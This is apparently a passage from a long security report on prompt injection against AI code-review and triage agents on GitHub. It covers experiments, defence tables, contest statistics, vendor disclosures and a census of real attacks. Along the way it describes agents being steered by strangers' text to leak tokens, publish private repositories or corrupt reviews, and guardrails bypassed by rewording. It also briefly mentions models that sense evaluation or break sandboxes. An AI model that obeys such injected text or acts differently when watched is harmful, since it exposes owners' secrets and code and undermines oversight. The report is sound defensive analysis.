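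The researchers also wrote Claude Code workflows for GitLab and for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried two of the attacks on each. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when delivered through the configuration file. They failed on GitLab when delivered through pull request text, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face one leaked a token in all five runs and the other corrupted the review once. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the stranger's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't check. AIShellJack, an earlier framework they cite, used a similar rules file to attack coding assistants in the developer's editor, and its malicious instructions succeeded up to 84% of the time.

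None of the zeros in the table proves that a model is safe. Isbarov and colleagues point out that 0 successes in 5 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. With no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval they use is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96,

which for n = 5 is 3.84 / 8.84. Getting this bound below 1% would take about 380 clean runs per attack. They also had a model reword two of the attacks ten ways for each route. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, every reworded configuration file worked and every reworded pull request failed, which makes it less likely that the result hung on one lucky phrase.

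### Why simulators missed the attacks

Many earlier tests of agents ran in simulators, where test software intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, 14 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14 and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. The other two simulators predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14. They still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, 79.7% of the time against 73.9%, because most of the live attacks failed.

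The simulators missed attacks because they don't model everything on a real runner, such as a token that the checkout step saved to disk. A simulated agent that follows the injected instructions and looks for the token finds nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack. The simulators also raised false alarms because they don't model the sandbox and network limits that block some attacks in practice.

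GitHub's own rules can also determine whether an attack works. One attack, which the researchers got from Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked in all five runs when they launched it from the repository owner's account. When they tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because GitHub doesn't provide information that the workflow needs to start.

The comparison is harsh on the simulators because six of its ten basic tasks depend on the state of a real runner, which the simulators' makers never meant to reproduce. A simulator that modelled the runner would do better. Still, a low score in one of these simulators is weak evidence about whether a workflow on GitHub will leak its token.

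### Countermeasures and their cost

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't save the token during checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
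| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, the inflated bill |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the pull request's description, the inflated bill |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, except that the agent can't merge |
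| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One corrupted review, the inflated bill |
| The first three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

The first defence takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's standard checkout step, with or without AI. For automatic review of outside contributions, they recommend using the first three defences together.

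The author filter blocks all nine attacks because they all come from people outside the trusted list. Meta suggested the same approach for its internal coding agent. However, the filter denies the service to the contributors whose work most needs review, and it doesn't protect against a malicious configuration file that someone has already merged.

For the agent that can only advise, the experiment scored each attack by its original aim, such as a misleading review or a leaked token, which is why that row looks like a complete failure. Removing the power to merge still does a lot to protect the main branch, because the attacker then needs a person to act on the bad review. The experiment didn't measure how often a person would.

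Only the author filter stops attacks that inflate the repository owner's bill. The attacker submits a very long pull request with instructions to keep working, which are hard to tell from a legitimate request. In the researchers' runs with Claude Opus 4.7, a successful attack cost the owner $1.11, and a refusal still cost $0.32 because the model had to read the text.

### Vendor-hosted applications

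These results all concern workflows, whose instructions and permissions sit in a file that anyone can copy from a public repository. Other research also focuses on workflows. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the reusable components from which teams build workflows. It distinguishes cases where a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt from cases where the agent's output, influenced by the stranger, reaches a later script. The label bot faces the second risk if one of its labels starts a job.

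A reviewer that runs on its vendor's servers is harder to study. Researchers can install it in a throwaway repository and send it hostile pull requests, but they can't see whether a failure came from the model, from a filter or from the way the vendor loads configuration files. They also can't keep the version constant, since the vendor may change it at any time. The GitInject results give anyone installing such a reviewer a reason to ask the vendor which branch its configuration files come from, though they don't show that vendor-hosted reviewers make the same mistake with those files.

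### Attackers who keep trying

GitInject uses a small set of attacks that its makers wrote, while Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks they had found on GitHub. Neither method shows what many determined people could achieve against a model, and a public competition gives a better idea of that.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with $40,000 in prizes, held on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It averaged 2.51% in the coding scenarios, some of which imitated pull request reviews, compared with 4.82%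 for agents that call other tools and 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen.

Contestants saw the agent's conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause. A stranger on GitHub usually wouldn't have this information, so the researchers regard the contest's success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But an attempt generally counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action in its final answer. Whether or not it hid the action, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried it out about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate. A stranger who wants the agent to push code doesn't need it to hide the push if nobody reads its answer before the push takes effect.

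Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Contestants used one template, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a reviewer uses can therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model they can find.

Adding a defence around the model may not make up for its weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others against prompt injection. Most had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, typically against a fixed list of known attacks. The researchers instead used software that scored each attack and used the score to choose the next one, and more than 500 people also tried by hand. Most of the defences then failed over 90% of the time.

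Two of the defenses closely resemble the markers and warnings that a reviewer's developer might put around a stranger's text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors, which scan text for attacks, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

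These attackers had large computing budgets, and some received the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger who posts issues gets far less feedback, so he would probably do worse. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. CaMeL and the label bot's fixed list restrict what a steered model can do. None of the 12 defences does this, so their failure isn't evidence against those two designs.

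### Rates in developers' system cards

The models in these studies have successors. Developers publish some injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but they choose which tests to report.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses a benchmark associated with Gray Swan. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from Anthropic, whose own model performed best.

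Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. In separate misuse tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. This low refusal rate might matter for configuration files, because if an application loads a stranger's file as the owner's instructions, an injection in that file reaches the model much like an ordinary request.

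Gray Swan later published its own tracker, which it says it funds independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A vendor can switch from one of these models to another without telling the service or the installer.

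OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that the company's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Tests against a fixed set of known attacks also made the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke look stronger than they were. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI measured 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol. If the report is right, about 3% of those attacks worked.

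The application around a model can change the attack success rate as much as a new model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the browser agent with Opus 5 resisted attack in all 129 test scenarios. By the formula for clean runs, 0 out of 129 is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.9%. That result is also specific to Anthropic's browser software, and a code reviewer that calls the same model may have none of those safeguards.

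The newest Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### From one attempt to many

Most of these rates are for one attempt or fifteen, but an outside attacker can make more. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over a hundred attempts.

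Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. In GitInject, every attack on GitHub either worked in all five trials or failed in all five. Posting such an attack a hundred times achieves no more than posting it once. If 1% of all possible attacks always work against a certain reviewer and the rest never do, a stranger who picks one at random and repeats it has a 1% chance of success. To have a 63% chance over a hundred attempts, he has to pick a new attack at random each time.

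Measurements fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model on an older Gray Swan benchmark, and the formula overestimates those rates.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

(The measured 63% matches the figure for p = 1% only by coincidence.) The gap probably arises because some targets are much harder than others, so the later attempts are mostly against the hard ones. In the public competition, too, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios despite about 12,000 attempts. Repeating a failed attack can still help, though, because chance seems to affect the outcome: in the competition, attacks that had beaten a model once sometimes failed against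 it on a second run.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker, because a person who learns from failures does better than one who picks at random. He can also practise in private. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a reviewer's prompt from its public workflow file, tested attacks directly against the model in under five seconds each, and then confirmed the one that worked in a single live run. The logs that David C recommends would show the target's maintainers only that live run. A vendor-hosted reviewer's prompt is secret, but an attacker could often install the same application in his own repository and practise there.

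Dependence between attempts affects GitHub differently than it affects one team. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's action. An attack with a 1% chance of working against each of 10,000 repositories with the same reviewer would compromise about 100 of them if the outcomes were independent. If the repositories all shared one outcome, there would be a 99% chance that none were compromised and a 1% chance that all 10,000 were. The expected number is the same, but a service has to plan very differently for the second case.

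### What rate would justify trust?

The injection rate a team can tolerate depends on what a successful injection can make the application do. If nothing depends on the label bot's labels and the model's context holds no secrets, a stranger who steers the bot gets a wrong label on his own issue, and a maintainer can correct it. If the bot already mislabels one issue in twenty without being attacked, an injection rate of 2% would hardly make it worse, and a team could reasonably tolerate a much higher rate.

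A comment is harder to take back, since GitHub may already have emailed it to everyone who follows the discussion. If the reviewer has seen only public text, the worst case is a misleading or embarrassing comment, and an attack success rate of 1% or 2% may be acceptable as long as people don't treat the comment as an approval. If the reviewer has also seen private code or a credential, one successful attack can permanently expose it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate "meaningful risk", which seems right for this reviewer. Removing the private material from the reviewer's context would help more than halving the success rate would.

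A single successful injection that pushes to the main branch may be enough to put a back door into everyone's copy of the software. Suppose a team expects 1,000 hostile attempts over the life of the project and accepts a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt has to be below 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts with no successes. That is more than the whole competition made against 13 models, and the result would cover only one version of one application against the attacks known at the time.

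Human maintainers also make mistakes, but there are fair reasons to require 300,000 clean trials only of applications. A stranger can't rehearse an attack on a private copy of a maintainer, as they can with an application, and a trick that fools one maintainer won't automatically fool thousands of others on the same day. Important projects also require a second person to approve a change, so they don't rely on a single maintainer's judgement.

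The published rates are good enough to justify trusting an application that sets labels, and some that write comments. No published test comes near the rate needed to allow unsupervised pushes. A rule that blocks a push until someone independent approves it doesn't depend on the rate. GitHub stages its own agents' writes for a similar reason.

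## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products

Security researchers have also attacked products that people were already using. They mostly targeted their own accounts and repositories, reported the flaw to the vendor and published their findings later. These reports don't measure how often an attack succeeds, but they can show whose token the application used, what the service checked and how the vendor responded.

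### Applications that act as their user

In 2023 OpenAI let outside developers offer plugins that ChatGPT could use to call other services. One of them, Chat with Code, connected ChatGPT to the user's GitHub account. *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT misuse this plugin. The user first had to ask ChatGPT to read the page, which required a second plugin that fetches websites. ChatGPT then followed the instructions and called Chat with Code, which in the demonstration made all of the user's private repositories public.

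The page's author had no rights over those repositories. But the user, who owned them and was entitled to publish the code, had authorised the plugin through OAuth. GitHub therefore received the requests from an approved app acting for the owner, and couldn't tell from them that a web page had prompted the change.

OpenAI told developers that it would reject any plugin that acted without asking the user for confirmation, yet Chat with Code was in the store and didn't ask. The blog's author counted 51 plugins that used OAuth among the 445 that OpenAI had approved, sampled a few and found more with the same kind of weakness. They contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems, with little result.

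A user complained on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly opened a GitHub issue, apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code plugin was switched on. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the topic reached the front page of a popular programmers' forum, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later because it did not require confirmation. Other plugins remained vulnerable.

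By 2025 an attacker could use GitHub's own MCP server, without needing a website or a second plugin. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this on a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions in the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, an assistant running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The assistant followed the instructions in the issue, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request disclosed the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

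The owner had permission for each step, both to read his private repositories and to open pull requests in his public one. The agent could do both because it worked on his account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. GitHub's permissions don't govern whether one session carries text from a private repository to a public one. Willison recalls in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that his main worry had been users who combined several MCP servers, but GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of his lethal trifecta.

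The attack also needed an inattentive user. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant says many choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that confirmation helps only if the user checks the details of every action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have protected even a careless user, because the agent couldn't have opened the private ones. Invariant recommends limiting access this way and restricting an agent to one repository per session, a rule the company's own product can enforce.

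Invariant calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but says in the same post that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching the server. The evidence fits the second description better, though GitHub has since made two changes. In August 2025 it began blocking tool calls that would expose a credential in a public repository, unless the user chooses to proceed. In December GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. Neither measure would have helped much against Invariant's attack, because a salary isn't a credential and the instructions in the issue were visible.

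The December release also introduced lockdown mode, which withholds text that people without push access (permission to change the code) have written in public repositories. It addresses Invariant's attack directly, but users have to switch it on. Someone had proposed a similar filter shortly after the attack became public, and DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would probably remove many useful contributions.

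Lockdown mode then turned out to have a flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, a server shared by several users made its lockdown queries with the credentials of whichever user had connected first. Like Tymshare's compiler, the server used one party's authority for another's request. The error was in ordinary code, which a programmer can correct.

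### A breach that needed no prompt injection

CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, was the most installed AI-assisted app on GitHub's marketplace when Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security examined it in January 2025. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how he signed up for a free trial, gave the reviewer access to a private repository of his own and opened a pull request there. Besides using a language model, CodeRabbit supports dozens of conventional checking tools, and one of these, RuboCop, executed a program that Amiet had included in the pull request.

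That program ran on CodeRabbit's production server and sent Amiet the server's environment variables, which included the private key of the company's GitHub App. Anyone with the key could request tokens for any of the more than 80,000 accounts and organisations that had installed the app. The tokens gave read and write access to code, issues and pull requests. An attacker could have copied private code, pushed commits or replaced the files that a project offers for download, but couldn't have edited workflow files directly, because the app lacked that permission.

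Amiet's title claims write access to a million repositories. The figure comes from CodeRabbit's website. He acknowledges that it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, so the GitHub key alone would have given access to fewer. To confirm the access, he only listed a few installations and CodeRabbit's own private repositories.

CodeRabbit's language model correctly warned in its review that the pull request contained a critical security risk, while another part of the application was executing the same code. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. Customers who let the bot review only their colleagues' work would have been just as exposed, because Amiet's pull request was in his own repository. The failure was in the trust that GitHub places in the application.

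This could have happened to a vendor whose product contained no AI, so it's a better argument for limiting every application than for a special rule about language models. CodeRabbit's customers could do little to limit the app themselves, because the company had set its permissions. These included write access to code, which a review tool that only comments doesn't need.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour of Amiet's report, replaced all relevant credentials within three hours and moved the tool into an isolated environment within twelve. The company normally ran its tools in isolation but had overlooked RuboCop. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

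Amiet advises vendors of tools like CodeRabbit to assume that the tools will run hostile code, give them no secrets and restrict their network access. This advice applies assumed compromise inside the application, but whoever installs the application can't see whether the vendor follows it. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports that he also gained control of the server behind another AI reviewer's GitHub app. An attacker could have used that server to get write access to customers' repositories. Some other vendors he contacted never replied, and he wrote in August 2025 that their products were still vulnerable.

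### Agents that run in GitHub Actions

An agent in GitHub Actions often runs on a machine that also holds the maintainers' credentials. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case, a stranger's text led the agent to disclose credentials somewhere on GitHub that the stranger could read. Many of the details below come from Guan's own account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

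| Product | Where the stranger's text was | What leaked | Bounty | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
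| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GITHUB_TOKEN and a personal access token | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The set-up determines who is exposed. GitHub Actions doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks by default, so an outsider can use the attack on Anthropic's reviewer only if the maintainers have changed that default. The default doesn't protect a Gemini workflow that starts on an issue, because it applies only to pull requests. The attack on Copilot needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the instructions were in an HTML comment. Copilot had three runtime protections that the other two products lacked, but Guan bypassed all three.

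GitHub's permission checks had little chance of catching these attacks because the agents leaked secrets through actions that are part of their normal work. Anthropic's and Google's agents posted the keys in comments, and Copilot put its credentials in a pull request. The failure was in the link between application and model, because the applications gave the model powerful tools on a machine that held credentials. Guan argues that an agent's need for secrets conflicts with its need to read untrusted text, and he recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets that its role requires.

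Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and told Guan that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review*, now advises maintainers to use it only on trusted pull requests and to require approval before workflows run for any external contributor. The vendor is thus telling customers not to rely on the application when strangers can supply its input, but this advice protects only the maintainers who read it.

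The fixes were narrow. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic blocked a single command instead of allowing only the tools that a security review requires, and that the attack still works in principle, though Guan didn't attempt a full bypass. Google left its agent with all its tools and added instructions about how to behave. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat defences of this kind almost every time.

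GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem a known issue it could not reproduce. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid the bounty, but described the exposure as an architectural limitation it had already identified. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub had published plans in March for tighter limits on secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic in Actions.

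The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities). Microsoft owns GitHub. A team that had pinned its workflow to an older version would have had no notice to upgrade.

Anthropic also publishes a more general tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, which labels issues, reviews pull requests and carries out commands. Isbarov and colleagues found this action in about 30,300 workflow files. It has a defence that the security reviewer lacked: it checks who triggered it and is meant to act only on text from trusted people. The author filter in the GitInject experiments works in much the same way.

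RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action accepted any GitHub App as a trusted actor. Anyone with a GitHub account can register an app, so a stranger's issue could pass the check if it came from a bot account. Underhill (2026), in *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, quotes RyotaK's description of the result as untrusted input reaching "a workflow designed to process only trusted input". GitHub's records would have shown that the bot couldn't write to the repository, but the action trusted it because it was an app.

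After that, the attack resembled Comment and Control, but the stolen credentials were more useful. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker could exchange them for an installation token of Anthropic's Claude GitHub App, with write access to code, issues and workflows. Restricting the job's GITHUB_TOKEN wouldn't have restricted this second token, because its permissions come from the app.

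Anthropic's repository for the action ran the same vulnerable workflow. An attacker could have taken over that repository and changed the action, and other projects would then have run the altered version. RyotaK says the flaw could have compromised any repository that used the workflow. The Hacker News (2026) describes the victims more narrowly as vulnerable public repositories, which fits an attack that starts when a stranger opens an issue.

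RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026. Anthropic fixed the central error within four days and made further changes through the spring, which The Hacker News says are all in version 1.0.94. It rated the issues 7.8 on the CVSS scale and paid a bounty. Microsoft (2026) then described a separate weakness in the same action. The agent's file-reading tool lacked a protection that applied to its shell commands, and could read the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked that access too.

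These repairs are not equally effective. Once the action stops treating every app as trusted, strangers can no longer get in that way, regardless of how the model would have responded to their text. Blocking one route to a key doesn't make the model any harder to steer, so a researcher or an attacker may find another route.

### GitLost and GitHub's own workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automated task in ordinary language, and an AI agent based on Claude or Copilot then carries it out in GitHub Actions. GitHub supplies both the service and much of the application. In July 2026, Levi published an attack on the product in *GitLost*, written for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

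The workflow in Levi's demonstration started when an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi wrote an issue as if it were a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a change of wording bypassed them.

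Levi says that the attacker needed no access or credentials, but the attacker would at least need a GitHub account to open the issue. The attack also depends on the organisation setting up the automatic assignment and giving the agent access to private repositories. The second choice matters more because GITHUB_TOKEN reaches only the repository that contains the workflow, so someone has to give wider access to a workflow that reads issues from the public. Without that access, the same issue could have produced an odd comment but no private text.

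A public reply from GitHub to GitLost is hard to find. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows describes a relevant control, the lockdown mode that GitHub also added to its MCP server. In the documentation's example, a stranger opens an issue to hijack a triage workflow. GitHub says that with lockdown on, the agent receives only content from trusted contributors. A team that wants its agent to answer the public can't use lockdown mode, because it would hide the public's questions from the agent.

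GitHub was better placed to stop this leak than most of the others, because it had a record of who wrote the issue, served the private file to the workflow, and received the request to post a public comment. A rule against public comments by any job that has read a private repository would have blocked the leak without GitHub having to judge whether the issue was hostile. This rule resembles Invariant's rule of one repository per session. It would also block some legitimate work, such as an agent that answers public questions using private documentation.

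### What a demonstration proves

Each attack proves that a leak or takeover was possible in a particular configuration. A single success refutes any claim that a product's design prevents such an attack. The table lists a condition that each attack needed besides the hostile text or code, and who could have removed it.

| Case | Condition | Who could have removed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat with Code | The plugin acted without confirmation | The plugin's developer or OpenAI |
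| GitHub MCP server | The agent had access to private repositories, and its user didn't check its actions | The user |
| CodeRabbit | One tool ran outside the isolated environment | CodeRabbit |
| Claude Code Security Review | An outsider's pull request started a job that held secrets | The maintainers |
| Gemini CLI Action | The agent could read the API key | Google or the maintainers |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A maintainer assigned an issue with hidden text | The maintainer or GitHub |
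| Claude Code GitHub Action | Any GitHub App counted as trusted | Anthropic |
| GitLost | A workflow open to public issues could read private repositories | The organisation |

In most rows, GitHub could not have removed the condition by itself. If it had relied on applications to keep repositories safe, it would have depended on OpenAI, CodeRabbit, Google, Anthropic and many maintainers making correct decisions, which it usually could not check. GitHub could always limit what a token could do, and a narrower token would have reduced the damage in nearly every case.

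The demonstrations can't show how often such attacks succeed, because researchers choose the configuration and publish the attempt that worked. Levi tried several variations before one got past the guardrails, but the resulting public comment doesn't show how many attempts it took. The demonstrations also can't show how many teams use the same configuration. Finding that out requires counting workflows and tokens across GitHub.

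Several of the discoverers also have a commercial interest in their findings. Invariant's post promotes its Guardrails and MCP-scan products, Noma sells a platform for securing agents, and Kudelski Security and GMO Flatt Security are security companies that may win clients with findings like these. This gives them a reason to choose dramatic titles. Amiet's reference to a million repositories and Invariant's to a "critical vulnerability" are both stronger than the text beneath them supports. The commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the attacks themselves, because CodeRabbit confirmed Amiet's finding, Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed Guan's, and Levi published links to the workflow run and the issue.

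A researcher's test on his own repository also cannot show whether criminals use the same methods. But RyotaK had evidence from elsewhere that attackers were already exploiting variants of the misconfigurations described in the article on Claude Code before it was published.

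## Real intrusions and attempts

Strangers do try to steer other people's agents on GitHub, though rarely. In a census completed in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text addressed to an AI agent but hidden on GitHub's pages. They judged 43 items to be attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Confirmed intrusions through a repository agent are harder to find, and the account of the best-documented one, at Cline, is incomplete. Intruders have so far done far more damage by stealing tokens from the companies that store them.

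### How the census worked

About 95 million of the items came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and include comments and posts dating back to August 2025.

Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of posts for typical attack phrases. Of the 123 results, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or using similar words by chance. They then looked for hidden text instead, using software to extract HTML comments, and found relevant ones in 4.9 million items. They used two language models to narrow these to 13,141. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from project templates, which GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests, so the apparent author hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

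| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A project directs its own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| A project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to fill in the section for humans |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | A forged note tells a triage agent that an issue has already passed review |

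Without the manual review, the study would have reported more than 20 times as many attacks. The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category. But the review couldn't recover any attacks that the models had already discarded.

### Whom the attackers chose

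Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal credentials, 16 tried to make an agent do the attacker a favour, and 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict. Twenty-four (56%) targeted an agent that the project's maintainers ran, usually one that triages issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's workflow files first.

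In July 2026, someone reported a crash in Google's Gemini CLI. The report looked ordinary to maintainers, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The instructions named the agent's shell tool and told the agent to save a disguised copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN where a later step might publish it.

Eleven of the 43 attacks are much less serious. One account filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that came to fix the problem to follow the account and star its projects. Of the other 32 attacks, 24, or three quarters, were directed at the maintainers' own agents.

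Nakibly and Babo found attacks in only four READMEs among the two million most-starred repositories. These four contained two distinct texts, each of which appeared in two copies of a repository.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deleted items were bait issues, which their own author had removed, so only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, and an agent that later searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

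### Would the attacks have worked?

The census shows what people posted, but not whether any target's agent obeyed. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. They gave each model a short prompt for the relevant job, such as triaging issues, and four imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. They also ran each item without its HTML comments, so that they could attribute an action to the hidden text only if the model didn't take it when that text was removed.

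GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied fully or partly with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). The other four (three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Terra) complied with none. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted the triage role. Luna complied with half of the attempts to forge a verdict, but only 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has a reason to choose a small, cheap model, so it could plausibly use the weakest model in the test for the job that attackers target most often.

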